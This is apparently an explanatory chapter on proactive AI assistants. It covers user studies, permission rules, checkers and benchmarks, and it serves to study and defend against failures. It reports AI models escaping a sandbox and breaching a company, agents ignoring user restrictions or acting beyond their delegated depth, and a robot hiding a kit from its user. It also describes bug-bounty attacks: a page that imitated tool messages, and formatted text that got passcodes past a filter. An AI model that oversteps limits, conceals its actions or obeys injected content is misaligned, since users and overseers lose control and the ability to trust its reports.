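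Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, worked out how a robot should help someone who sees only part of what it does. In their example, a rescue commander needs a medical kit that is somewhere on one floor of a building. A robot on that floor knows where the kit is, but she can't see what the robot does inside the rooms. The paper sets three principles for helping her:

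- The help must lower her cost of reaching her goal, compared with doing it alone.
- She must be able to recognise that saving.
- The help should keep her overall cost low, including the time she spends waiting for the robot and following what it does.

The paper represents her knowledge as a belief, meaning the set of all situations that fit what she has observed so far. An action she can't observe leaves her belief unchanged. After a silent milk order, Ana still believes there is no milk, so her best plan is still to go to the shop. The second principle therefore requires that the cheaper plan be one she would choose herself, given what she now knows. Among the plans that pass this test, the robot looks for the one that achieves

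$$\min\; \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta C \quad \text{with } \Delta C < 0 \text{ and } k < L$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the robot takes before she starts, $\Delta C$ is her cost with help minus her lowest cost without it, and $L$ is the longest wait she would accept. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much waiting counts. In one rescue problem, the commander needed 15 steps on her own. With $\alpha = 0.2$, she waited through 11 of the robot's steps and then needed 3 of her own. With $\alpha = 0.8$, she waited through 3 of the robot's steps and then needed 5 of her own.

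Kulkarni and colleagues tested the second principle by showing drawings of the robot's behaviour to people recruited online. Each person saw two versions that differed in a single action. When the robot left the kit in a room without showing it to the commander, 6 of 31 people thought it was helping her. When it first showed her what was in its wagon, 25 did. In a second study, the extra action was an announcement that four rooms were empty, and the number who thought the robot was helping rose from 6 to 24 of 27. People also rated the task as much easier with the extra action. In the first study, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale, since people now knew where to look.

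The model's assumptions are that the robot knows the person's goal and that she pays attention to what it shows her. A message that Ana never opens has the same effect on her belief as no message.

The second study also shows a danger in this approach. The commander's goal was to find all the medical kits on the floor. The robot collected two, left one for her and took the other away. Kulkarni and colleagues count this as hiding unnecessary complexity, because it made her task easier to plan. But she would have finished believing that she had every kit. Someone who oversees an assistant needs to know more than how it has helped, so Ana should hear that milk is on its way and that the assistant cancelled Ben's order to avoid a duplicate.

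### Five experiments with unasked help

Five experiments measured how people react to unasked help. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) and *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested coding assistants. *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied story writing. Otmani, Bodonhelyi, Bühler and Kasneci tested an AI tutor, in an experiment that the Technical University of Munich summarises in *Should AI Ask First?* (2026). In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), Harari and Amir asked working adults to imagine that an AI offered to help them at work.

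| Study | Participants | What they did | Who or what helped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | 18 computer science students | Three coding tasks of up to 30 minutes, each with a different version of the assistant | GPT-4 |
| *Need Help?* | 65 students | 20 minutes of coding with a proactive assistant and 20 with an ordinary chatbot | GPT-4o |
| Yin and colleagues | 15 writers | Two story outlines, 45 minutes each | Another participant, who chose among suggestions from DeepSeek-V3 |
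| TUM | 81 learners | A 14-minute video on Bayes' theorem, with a test before and after | An AI mentor that either spoke first or waited |
| Harari and Amir | 761 and 571 full-time workers in the US | Read a short scene and answered questions about it | Nobody; the scene only described the help |

In the study with the largest samples, nobody received any help. The other studies observed real work, but with only 15 to 81 people each and for one session. In the writing study, half of the 30 participants played the AI, a method called "Wizard of Oz". These helpers could see the writer's face and hear them think aloud, so they often knew better than a product would when to help.

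### Did people get more done?

The clearest gain is in *Need Help?*, where students completed 12% to 18% more of the coding tasks with a proactive assistant than with an ordinary chatbot. But only the proactive assistant could read the student's code, so some of the gain may come from not having to copy code into a chat window. Testing a chatbot that could read the code but waited for a question would have separated this effect from the effect of unasked help.

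Pu and colleagues built three versions of a coding assistant on the same model. One responded only to requests. Another also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative, but nothing on the screen showed where it was working. The full version, Codellaborator, added a cursor for the AI, a bubble describing what it was doing, and conversation threads attached to specific lines of code.

Students took about 35 seconds to read and make sense of each response in the request-only version and 19 to 20 seconds in the two proactive versions, but the proactive versions gave them far more responses to read. Multiplying the averages by the number of interactions gives about 5.6 minutes of reading per student with the request-only version, 6.7 with the plain proactive version and 5.4 with Codellaborator. Several students felt more efficient with proactive help, but the time to finish a task, about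 17 minutes on average, did not differ significantly between versions.

In the writing study, people wrote 1.2 times as fast just after a suggestion as they did over the whole session, not counting text they accepted from the AI. Eight of the 15 said that suggestions helped when they were stuck. But the helpers tried to step in when a writer paused or frowned, so writers may have sped up afterwards even without help. Nobody wrote without suggestions, so there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from them.

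In the tutoring experiment, learners interacted much more when the mentor spoke first, but without a measurable benefit. They exchanged 10.5 messages with it on average, compared with 2.9 when it waited, and the share who never interacted fell from 31.8% to 8.1%. TUM concludes that learners were almost four times as likely to interact, but that is the ratio between the shares who never interacted. The share who did interact rose from about 68% to 92%, or by roughly a third.

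Both groups scored better after the video, and the difference in their improvement was not statistically significant. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, and a single 14-minute lesson gives little time for one to develop. Still, a company that judged the unasked help by message counts alone would have considered it a great success, even though it produced no detectable extra gain in correct answers.

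### When to speak up

Pu and colleagues based their timing on research into interruptions, which suggests that people mind an interruption least when their mental workload is low or when they have just finished a part of a task. The assistant considered stepping in when the student:

- had done nothing for 30 seconds
- completed a block of code
- ran the program
- pasted in several lines
- wrote a comment
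- kept a passage selected for 15 seconds

The assistant stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions and ignored or overlooked 35%. The remaining 12% were disruptions, in which a student turned to the assistant, found its contribution unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it.

Students engaged with 73% of interventions when they pasted code and 67% when they ran the program. Both actions leave something new to discuss, such as an error message. Students ignored about half of the interventions at the end of a code block, though it seemed an equally natural break. Many of these interventions only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the student needed more help. A break in the work is therefore a good time to speak only if the assistant has something new to discuss.

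Inactivity was a poor sign of low workload. Students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard, and they wanted to try for themselves before getting help. Comments led to engagement in 69% of cases, but they were also ambiguous, because some students were only writing notes to themselves and did not expect the assistant to treat them as instructions. Ana's assistant would face the same problem if she stood still in front of the open fridge, since she could be stuck or planning a menu.

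The assistant in *Need Help?* used much shorter waits. It offered suggestions after five seconds of inactivity, but not while the student was typing or within 20 seconds of the last suggestion or interaction. If a program failed, it responded immediately. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the student could open, preview in the code or delete, which may have made the shorter waits more tolerable.

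The researchers also tried a more persistent version that cut the 20-second interval to five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and dropped some of the instructions that guided what the suggestions contained. Students still got more done than with the chatbot, but the share who preferred the proactive assistant fell by half. Because three things changed at once, frequency may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that output and satisfaction can move in opposite directions, so a developer who measures only output could make an assistant steadily more annoying without noticing.

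### How visible to be

Students rated how disruptive each version of Pu and colleagues' assistant was, and how aware they were of what the AI was doing, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Disruption | Awareness of the AI's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to requests | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Proactive, no visible presence | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Proactive, with cursor and threads (Codellaborator) | 3.8 | 5.4 |

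In the study by Pu and colleagues, unasked help disrupted people more than help on request, and people lost track of the AI when it worked without showing itself. The evidence for both findings is much firmer than the evidence that the AI's visible presence helped. Pu and colleagues conclude that this presence reduced disruption and improved awareness, and the averages are consistent with that, but both differences between the two proactive versions could be due to chance ($p = 0.131$ for disruption). Eight of the 18 students said the visible presence helped them follow the AI, and four found the cursor distracting.

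This loss of awareness occurred even though the AI and the student were working in the same window, on a single file. A dot that works on its own cloud computer is much harder to keep track of.

### A threat to competence

Unasked help can imply that the person can't manage alone. Harari and Amir studied this as "self-threat", an experience that challenges someone's view of themselves as capable and independent. Participants imagined preparing a presentation for a client and either asking for help or seeing a message pop up that began "let me help you with this". The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

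With ChatGPT, average self-threat was 2.37 for requested help and 2.70 for unasked help. This difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be too small to notice in most individuals. With Taylor, the human colleague, it rose from 1.83 for requested help to 2.83 for unasked help, or about 0.8 standard deviations. The difference between Taylor and ChatGPT came almost entirely from requested help, which people found more threatening from ChatGPT. Unasked help from the two did not differ significantly in how threatening it was.

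The second experiment, which Harari and Amir registered in advance, used only an AI, an imaginary add-on for PowerPoint. Unasked help again raised self-threat, this time by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was modest in both experiments, and it may depend on the task. Harari and Amir chose a presentation because other people judge it and it reflects on the person who made it. An assistant that rewrites Ana's job application could well offend her more than one that notices the milk is low.

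People's sense of control fell in several of the other studies too. TUM reports that learners felt they had less choice and control when the mentor spoke first. In interviews, six of Pu and colleagues' students worried about losing control, and one said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". However, questionnaire ratings of control in that study did not differ significantly between versions. The effect may be absent, or the study, with 18 people, may have been too small to detect it. The tutoring result is the stronger evidence because it comes from a direct comparison in a larger group using a working system.

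### A question or a finished result

A common remedy is to have the assistant ask first. Harari and Amir tested this in their second experiment. One group read that the AI offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed, and another read that it had already made a draft presentation. Self-threat averaged 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the finished draft, which was not a significant difference. The option to decline may not reassure people who feel insulted by the help itself.

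The offer also asked the user to upload the data, while the finished draft came with the work done. If asking permission made people feel better and the extra chore made them feel worse, the two effects could have cancelled out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a confirmation step has no value. Even if it doesn't reduce self-threat, it would keep an unwanted draft from reaching a client.

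Yin and colleagues compared two kinds of suggestions for story writers, both shown in the same sidebar. In one session, writers received finished sentences that they could add to the story with one click. In the other, they received questions and ideas about the plot that they had to work out themselves. With the questions and ideas, writers felt more autonomy and more ownership of the story, and they thought their skills had improved more. They also found the work more mentally demanding and felt more time pressure. Across sessions, writers who accepted more suggestions reported less autonomy.

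These results are compatible with Harari and Amir's. The imaginary PowerPoint add-on asked for permission to take over the work, whereas the questions about the plot left the work with the writer. For Ana, "Shall I order the usual?" is like the add-on's request, and "Is anyone coming who doesn't eat meat?" is like the plot questions. The second question gives her more influence over the dinner but takes more of her time. With only fifteen writers, who filled in 11 ratings per session, the study can't establish how large any of these differences are.

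The writing study also showed that delay can easily make even a well-formed suggestion less useful. Writers had often moved on to the next sentence by the time an idea had passed through the model and the helper. One writer complained that plot ideas came too late to revise what was already on the page. A suggestion that comes as a finished sentence is at least easy to discard.

### Switching the assistant off, or no longer checking it

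A user who feels displaced may turn the assistant off. Harari and Amir come closest to measuring this, by asking people how likely they were to use the AI again. In their first experiment, the average rating was 66.1 after requested help and 57.2 after unasked help. In the second, it was 58.7 after requested help, 51.5 after an offer and 55.6 after a finished draft. People who felt more threatened also gave lower ratings, and in a statistical model that feeling accounted for part of the drop. But participants reported both in the same questionnaire, so a general dislike of the AI could explain both.

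People's statements about future use after reading a few sentences are also weak evidence of what they will do. None of the five experiments recorded whether anyone switched off an assistant they could have kept. Harari and Amir cite a workplace field study by Liao and colleagues (2016), which found that employees often left proactive help unused. That study is closer to real behaviour, but it concerns assistants from a decade ago.

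The opposite reaction is relief. Half of the students in Pu and colleagues' study came to rely on the AI to write the code while they reviewed it. Reviewing is in principle a form of oversight, but one student admitted to "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". Another noticed that the AI was taking over and went back to giving it one small instruction at a time so they could check each result. Both reactions appeared within a 90-minute session, among students who knew that researchers were watching.

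Pu and colleagues observed this reliance and heard about it in interviews, but they did not measure how well the students checked the code. To do that, researchers would have to plant known mistakes in the assistant's work, count how many each person caught, and repeat the count after weeks of use. People can similarly get used to confirming approval requests without reading them.

Larger trials in everyday settings have begun. *Let LLM Tutors Ask First* (Lee, Youn and colleagues, 2026) reports on proactive tutoring in an online class of 1,500 students. Even a small change in how often people turn a feature off would be detectable in a group that large. A decline in checking is harder to detect because it may not leave any trace in the records. If Ana approves the basket within two seconds, the log entry is the same whether she recognised her usual order at a glance or didn't look at it at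 all.

If Ana turns the assistant off, she loses its help, but it stops ordering things. If she leaves it on but stops checking what it does, her reaction is less visible and riskier for oversight, because the assistant's mistakes still affect her kitchen, her bank account and Ben.

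## Limits set in advance: what the assistant may do alone

A standing rule is a limit or permission, set in advance, that applies to every action of a given kind, such as "order groceries without asking, up to £40". Ana thinks about it once, when she has time, and it covers every later order, even on days when she isn't checking. The drawback is that she has to decide before she knows anything about the particular order.

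To order milk, the model sends the harness a request that specifies the shop's app, the function ("place order"), the items and the price. The harness checks these details against the rules, then allows the request, blocks it or asks Ana to approve it. If two rules conflict, a cautious design follows the stricter one. The harness applies a default when no rule fits. This default is often the most important rule in the set, because nobody can list everything an assistant might do.

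### What a rule can refer to

| Basis of the rule | Example for Ana's assistant | What the harness needs to know | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Use the shop, never the bank | Where the request is going | One app offers many kinds of action |
| Reading or writing | Read mail, don't send any | Which function the model is calling | Reading already exposes private material |
| Amount | Up to £40 an order | The price and the total so far | Many small orders |
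| Kind of action | Never start a subscription | What the action amounts to in each app | A free trial that turns into a subscription |
| Reversibility | Order alone if Ana can cancel | The shop's terms, and whether Ana will look in time | A cancellation fee |
| People affected | Ask before spending Ben's money | Who Ben is and what he pays for | Facts that no app contains |

The harness can read the app, the function and the price from the request, but not whether Ana can reverse an order or whether Ben will pay for part of it. Somebody has to record those facts beforehand, or the model has to judge them each time. If the model judges them, the rule is only as reliable as its judgement. This makes rules that protect other people the hardest to enforce.

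A spending cap needs to limit the running total as well as each order, because ten £39 orders would each pass a £40 limit. The assistant also needs separate permission to buy. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends telling a dot that a $100 budget for a coffee maker is a maximum and doesn't authorise it to buy one.

### Enforced limits and instructed limits

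Ana's £40 limit can be instructed or enforced. An instructed limit is a sentence in the model's context, and the model works out each time whether it applies. An enforced limit is code in the harness that stops the request if the price is above £40.

Both forms give the same result as long as the model makes no mistakes. Suppose it means to buy twelve eggs but puts twelve boxes of twelve in the basket, at £3.50 a box. If it still thinks it is buying one box, it assumes a total of £3.50, and an instructed limit gives it no reason to ask. The harness takes the real total of £42 from the shop's checkout and stops the order.

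An instructed limit can also drop out of the context, as it did when an OpenClaw user's agent began deleting her email. A prompt injection can contradict the limit, and sometimes a model doesn't follow it. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in OpenAI's own tests GPT-5.5 scored 94% on asking for confirmation in general, and almost 100% for payments and high-stakes messages. If Ana's assistant took 20 ordinary actions a week that required confirmation, and had an independent 6% chance of not asking each time, it would fail to ask at least once in 71% of weeks.

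OpenAI's tests may not resemble Ana's week, and dots run on newer models. But a newer model doesn't always keep to its limits better. Based on OpenAI's documentation of the next model, thezvi concluded in *GPT-5.6* that the model had an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions".

Enforced limits have other weaknesses. They cap the damage without improving the decision, so a useless order for £39 still goes through. They also apply only where a developer has put them. If the limit is in the shop's plugin and the assistant also has a browser, it can place a blocked order through the shop's website instead.

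The software that enforces a limit can fail too. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two models OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 broke out of an isolated environment, gained internet access and breached another company, Hugging Face. This is a good reason not to give an assistant dangerous tools it doesn't need.

### What a dot may do alone

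OpenAI applies one of its strictest limits to "proactive research", in which a dot looks for useful information without being asked. According to the company's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the dot may look through the apps its user has connected and keep notes for itself. The tools it uses for this research give it no direct way to message anyone else, edit anything through a plugin, or operate a browser or computer. Neither the user's rules nor the dot can lift this restriction.

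OpenAI told Engadget that the research tools themselves are read-only, which makes this an enforced limit. It protects well against hidden instructions in an email the dot reads, because the research process has no tool for carrying them out. But the dot can later act on its notes with its other tools, under its ordinary rules, so a note planted by such an email could still do harm.

OpenAI supplies built-in rules for when a dot acts independently and when it asks. Users can add Custom Rules, which, according to Digital Trends, sort actions into those the dot can perform alone, those that need approval, and those it may not perform. Custom Rules can loosen or tighten the built-in rules, but according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026), critical actions such as changing an account password always require the person. Enterprise administrators can also switch off the dot's cloud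 browser, network access and cloud computer separately.

It is harder to tell how far the software enforces the rules about asking permission. In December, OpenAI said users approve every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, its payment service, which sounds like a fixed step in the checkout. It also said dots had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". A fixed program would follow the same rule every time, so "less likely" suggests the model makes at least some of these decisions.

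Tom's Guide notes that Wallet requires biometric verification as well as approval, but that a dot can also make approved purchases with a card saved on a shop's website. It recommends the same spending rule for every payment method.

The coarsest control is choosing which apps the assistant can access. Dots share their plugin permissions with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If Ana once connected her mailbox to ChatGPT to find a receipt, her dot may be able to read the mailbox too. Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), which retells a TechCrunch report from October, reports that dots did not accept read-only access to cloud storage. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, admitted that the company needed to build "super granular" controls. In December, OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center where users can manage what dots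 can access and do.

Meta's Muse has permissions for each app, which are easy to understand. But a mailbox contains both shopping receipts and letters from a doctor, and a permission for the whole app can't treat them differently. A rule about a type of action, such as "never send anything", works across every app but takes more thought to write.

Neither kind of rule controls what an assistant infers from material it is allowed to read. TechCrunch noted that Muse had drawn criticism for building profiles of users' relatives and friends. A rule about sending or buying would not prevent this, because an assistant can build a profile without doing either.

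### A rule set for Ana, and what it misses

Ana could start with seven rules:

1. Read mail, the calendar and the kitchen camera, and keep private notes: alone.
2. Fill shopping baskets and write drafts: alone.
3. Order food from the usual shop: alone, up to £40 an order and £80 a week, if Ana can cancel for at least two hours.
4. Send a message to anyone except Ana: ask.
5. Move things with the robot: alone for Ana's dishes, ask for everything else, never if the object is hot or sharp.
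6. Delete files, start subscriptions or change passwords: never.
7. Anything else: ask.

At nine on Thursday morning, the assistant orders £38 of lasagne ingredients. Rule 3 allows the order because it is from the usual shop and within both caps, and Ana can cancel it until noon. But Ben bought the same ingredients the evening before, and he pays half of every grocery bill, so he owes £19 for the second set. The default in rule 7 doesn't stop the order, because it applies only when no other rule fits.

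Ana could require the assistant to check a shared shopping list before ordering. Provided Ben keeps the list up to date, this would work better than adding "ask before spending Ben's money". The request to the shop includes a payment card but not how the two of them split their bills, so the assistant couldn't tell from the request whether it was spending Ben's money. If Ana records that they share all food costs, the assistant will ask about every order and rule 3 becomes useless. It would also be asking Ana, who doesn't know what Ben bought.

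The rules can also prevent useful help. Suppose the camera shows a tea towel lying too close to a lit hob. Under rule 5 the robot has to ask before moving it, but Ana is in a meeting. She could add an exception for emergencies, but that part of the rule would then depend on the model's judgement of what counts as one.

### Proactivity-Gym: good work at the wrong depth

Ana's rules are short and explicit, but an agent often has to work out its limits from a remark, an earlier approval or a complaint. Oh and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with Proactivity-Gym, ten simulated scenarios lasting 7 to 10 days each. They cover areas such as travel, shopping, finance and health, and include 124 tasks, some of which arise only if the agent took a certain step earlier. Messages arrive as simulated time passes, and the agent uses tools to change calendars, orders and files.

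Each scenario has three user personas who delegate different amounts of authority. In one scenario, Jordan is considering a monitor that costs £160 with its cable. All three personas let the agent read records and keep private notes. The "Reviewer" wants to approve even a saved purchase plan, the "Planner" allows the plan but not the purchase, and the "Operator" allows this £160 purchase as well. Placing the order without asking is therefore an overstep for the Reviewer and the Planner, but it is what the Operator wants.

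In Oh and colleagues' simulation, a language model plays the user, but a fixed program decides whether to approve, decline or postpone each permission request. The model only words the reply. The program does not permit actions it doesn't recognise. The environment then checks the agent's actions against the recorded decision, so a careless "sure" from the simulated user can't authorise anything. An enforced limit in a real assistant works on the same principle.

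The researchers tested nine models in up to three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), making 23 combinations with 90 runs each. They used four main scores:

- Task capability, from 0 to 100, measures whether the agent found the user's needs and did the work well.
- Depth agreement is the share of tasks in which the agent went exactly as far as the user wanted.
- Prioritising is the share of runs in which the agent chose the more urgent of two competing tasks and explicitly postponed the other.
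- Judged trust, from 1 to 5, is how much two other language models thought the user would trust the agent.

| Model and harness | Task capability | Depth agreement | Prioritising | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 50.5% | 62.2% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 54.3% | 41.1% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 50.2% | 19.4% | 3.86 |
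| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 46.6% | 7.2% | 3.52 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Codex | 18.8 | 35.5% | 0.0% | 2.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Codex | 14.4 | 44.0% | 0.6% | 2.13 |

Across runs, task capability and depth agreement correlated only weakly ($r = 0.34$), with a linear relationship accounting for about 12% of the variation in depth agreement. Over all 23 combinations, capability ranged from 14 to 67, while depth agreement stayed between 36% and 54%. More capable models are somewhat better at respecting the user's preferred depth, but much less so than their other results would suggest.

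The models did the main runs with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably lowered their task scores but seems to have made little difference to depth agreement. As GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was increased in Codex, its capability rose from 50 to 59, but its depth agreement stayed between 51% and 54%.

Many of the errors came from doing too little. In 77% of cases where the user had delegated an action, agents ended the task without a valid attempt at it. Some of this reflects inability, since the smallest models could do very little of the work. But even Opus 5, the most capable model, failed to make a valid attempt in 46% of these cases. Agents also matched the preferred depth more often when users wanted to review the work than when they wanted to delegate it.

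For a related reason, agents had difficulty prioritising. On average, they chose the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. The second measure is strict, because an agent that left the other task for later without saying so got no credit.

The language models' trust ratings correlated much more strongly with task capability (0.70) than with depth agreement (0.23). Opus 5 averaged 4.25 out of 5 for trust even though it chose the wrong depth nearly half the time. A developer who relies on such ratings could easily conclude that users will trust an assistant that keeps ignoring their limits.

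### Losing trust after a correct result

Oh and colleagues also ran a study with 30 people, all of whom used language models several days a week and 24 of whom were students. Participants read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week, imagined they were its user, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session or reminder. On day 2 the agent asks, and the user approves. On day 4 it adds a correct session in a free slot without asking, and reports what it has done.

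Average trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's preferred depth stopped doing so. It rose by only 1.27 points when an agent that had ignored the preference began to respect it. In logs where the agent respected the preference, broke it and then respected it again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants still rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness, so they approved of what the agent had just done but trusted it less than they had at the start.

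Participants tolerated needless questions more than unapproved actions. They chose between an agent that did complete work but went against the user's preference about approval and one that followed the preference but left out some details. When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that asked but left out details. When the user had delegated the action, only 15.0% went to the agent that acted but left out details, and the rest went to the agent that asked needlessly but did complete work. Repeated questions still lowered trust. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

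Participants read logs, which is different from finding an unexpected entry in their own calendars. The questionnaire also asked, right after the trust rating, about the agent's decision to check or go ahead, which may have made participants pay more attention to that decision. However, the results don't seem to depend on participants' own preferences. When two agents did equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's wishes in 86% of cases where they shared those wishes and 91% where they didn't.

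Participants also cared about when the agent worked. They accepted only 26.7% of offers when the help was correct but would compete with the user's current task, and 97.8% when the agent would work overnight but its work would need correcting in the morning. The result is encouraging for limits like the one on a dot's unprompted research, because an assistant can gather a lot of material overnight without permission to send or change anything.

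### How much freedom to grant

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people increase as users cede control. They describe five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on how the program runs. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They oppose systems that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints" and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

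They argue in part that errors compound. A chatbot's false statement may have no effect beyond the conversation, but an agent's can lead it to choose the wrong tool and then base its next step on that tool's output.

The paper's evidence is mostly conceptual. Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, companies and news reports, then analysed how each level of autonomy affects values such as safety, accuracy and efficiency. They did not measure how often agents at different levels cause harm. They acknowledge that autonomy can have benefits, such as making a system more helpful.

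Their highest level is awkward to apply to a product like dots. A dot creates and runs code, for example to turn a finished design into a working app, but it also works within built-in rules. For oversight, it seems more useful to ask whether an assistant can change or bypass its own limits. A dot can't lift the restriction on its unprompted research, even though it can write code for other tasks.

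OpenAI's recent experience supports part of the case for caution. According to CBS News, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The new model was less lazy than its predecessors. Proactivity-Gym reports a small example of the same trade-off. Moving Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised its task capability by 4.6 points but lowered its depth agreement by 3.8.

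The gym's most striking failure, not acting on delegated tasks, seems to support the opposite view. But counting failures doesn't settle the dispute, because one wrong payment can do more harm than many unfilled baskets.

Developers want their assistants to ask for permission less often. Embiricos said that OpenAI had received criticism for the conservative early settings of dots, which asked constantly, and that the company would adjust them. The gym's results support the complaint, because agents often held back when users had delegated the work, and repeated needless questions lowered people's trust.

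"Permission you've already given", the phrase OpenAI used in December, could mean a standing rule that allows grocery orders up to £40, or it could mean that Ana approved last week's basket. In the language-class log, the user had approved one review session, and trust fell when the agent added the next one on its own. The evidence therefore supports asking less often where a user has clearly granted a standing permission, but not where the assistant infers one from earlier approvals. Tom's Guide suggests explicitly telling the dot that approval of one message does not cover future messages.

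A compromise is to start with narrow permissions and widen them as the assistant builds up a record. Oh and colleagues recommend adjusting the intervention depth for each task with experience. It takes a fairly long record to justify this statistically. If each order independently has the same chance $e$ of being unwanted, the chance of $n$ good orders in a row is $(1-e)^n$. To rule out an error rate of 10% or more at the usual 95% confidence level, Ana needs

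$$0.9^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so } n \ge 29$$

For an error rate of 3%, about what the earlier calculation allowed when Ben shares the cost, she needs 99 good orders in a row. At one order a week, even the first 29 take about seven months.

Even a long record may not apply to the next order. OpenAI expanded the family of models behind dots between September and December, so a dot's record from October may partly describe a different model. Good grocery orders are also weak evidence that the assistant can be trusted with email. If Ana approved some baskets without looking, the record may contain mistakes she counted as successes.

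Oh and colleagues did not compare agents whose permissions widened over time with agents whose permissions stayed fixed, so their experiments don't show whether gradual widening works. The loss of trust after a single overstep suggests that an assistant should lose a permission quickly and regain it slowly. The user should decide whether to widen a permission. For example, after Ana has approved 29 baskets unchanged, the assistant could ask whether it may order up to £40 alone, and keep seeking approval for each basket until she agrees. The new permission could expire when the company replaces the model, since Ana's record of approvals would describe the old one.

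## Approval of single actions

Under rule 4 in Ana's set, the assistant needs approval before it sends a message to anyone except her. An approval is a person's consent to one particular action before the assistant carries it out. Ana now has an actual case to consider, which she didn't have when she wrote her rules, but she may have only ten seconds to consider it.

For example, Carla, one of Friday's dinner guests, emails Ana on Wednesday night that her train arrives at 8:40 pm, but dinner is at 8. Ana is busy and doesn't reply. On Thursday morning the assistant finds the email during a periodic review and infers that Ana will want to start at 9 and tell the other four guests.

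### From draft to sent email

The email then goes through five steps:

1. The assistant writes the complete email, including the addresses, and gives the harness a request to send it.
2. The harness applies Ana's standing rules and finds that it has to ask.
3. A separate checker, which is a second program or model that can block an action or refer it to the user, examines the request. It might notice that one address belongs to Tom at the letting agency, and not to the Tom who is coming to dinner.
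4. Ana sees the request and approves, edits or refuses it.
5. If she approves, the harness sends exactly the email she saw. If she refuses or doesn't answer, it sends nothing.

The last step is easy to get wrong because the assistant keeps working while it waits. It might fix a typo and add another recipient at the same time. To catch such changes, the harness can save the version Ana saw and compare it with the version the assistant tries to send. If they differ, the assistant has to ask again. Muse similarly ties approval to a single payment. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, it pays through Stripe's Link service, which generates a one-time virtual card number for each approved transaction.

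An exact match doesn't help if the facts have changed. Suppose Ana approves the email at noon, but Carla wrote at eleven that she had found an earlier train. The harness would send the approved email for a reason that no longer holds. An approval should expire after a while, and the assistant should recheck its reason just before it acts.

### What Sentinel examines

If the assistant misread Carla's email while drafting, it may well misread it again while checking its own draft. The checker therefore has to be separate, and the assistant must not be able to switch it off. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how Meta tries to achieve this. The agent works inside a closed-off part of its virtual machine, and the security services run outside that part. Even with full administrator rights inside it, the agent has only an ordinary user's rights on the machine as a whole.

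The best known of these services is Sentinel, which controls everything that leaves the virtual machine. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the traffic. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and that Sentinel asks the person for permission when needed. A second set of models and classifiers checks the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections, among other things. Muse also works with stand-ins for passwords, and another service inserts the real ones as a request leaves the machine, so an attacker who deceives the agent can't get it to reveal them.

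A check on outgoing traffic can catch actions that nobody would think of submitting for approval. OpenAI points out that an agent can leak private data by loading an image or previewing a link in the background, where the user may never notice. Ana doesn't want to approve every image, so software has to handle these cases. A list of trusted websites isn't enough, because a link to a trusted site can redirect the agent to another one.

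However, the traffic contains little information about what Ana wants. An email to the wrong Tom looks much like an email to the right one, and nothing in the email shows whether she would rather start dinner without Carla. Sentinel can refer the email to her, but she still has to judge whether it is what she wants.

Sheasha expects these systems to make Muse's mistakes much less frequent and less damaging, but the numbers Meta has published since then come mainly from paying outsiders to find flaws. By November the company had rewarded 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. In one, a web page imitated the messages of Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect that attack and 100 variations of it, but its disclosure includes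 neither independent validation nor a false-positive rate.

In another finding, specially formatted text got emailed one-time passcodes past the filter meant to hide them from Muse. Banks and shops use these codes to confirm that a person approves a login or payment. An assistant that can read the code can give an approval that was supposed to come from its user.

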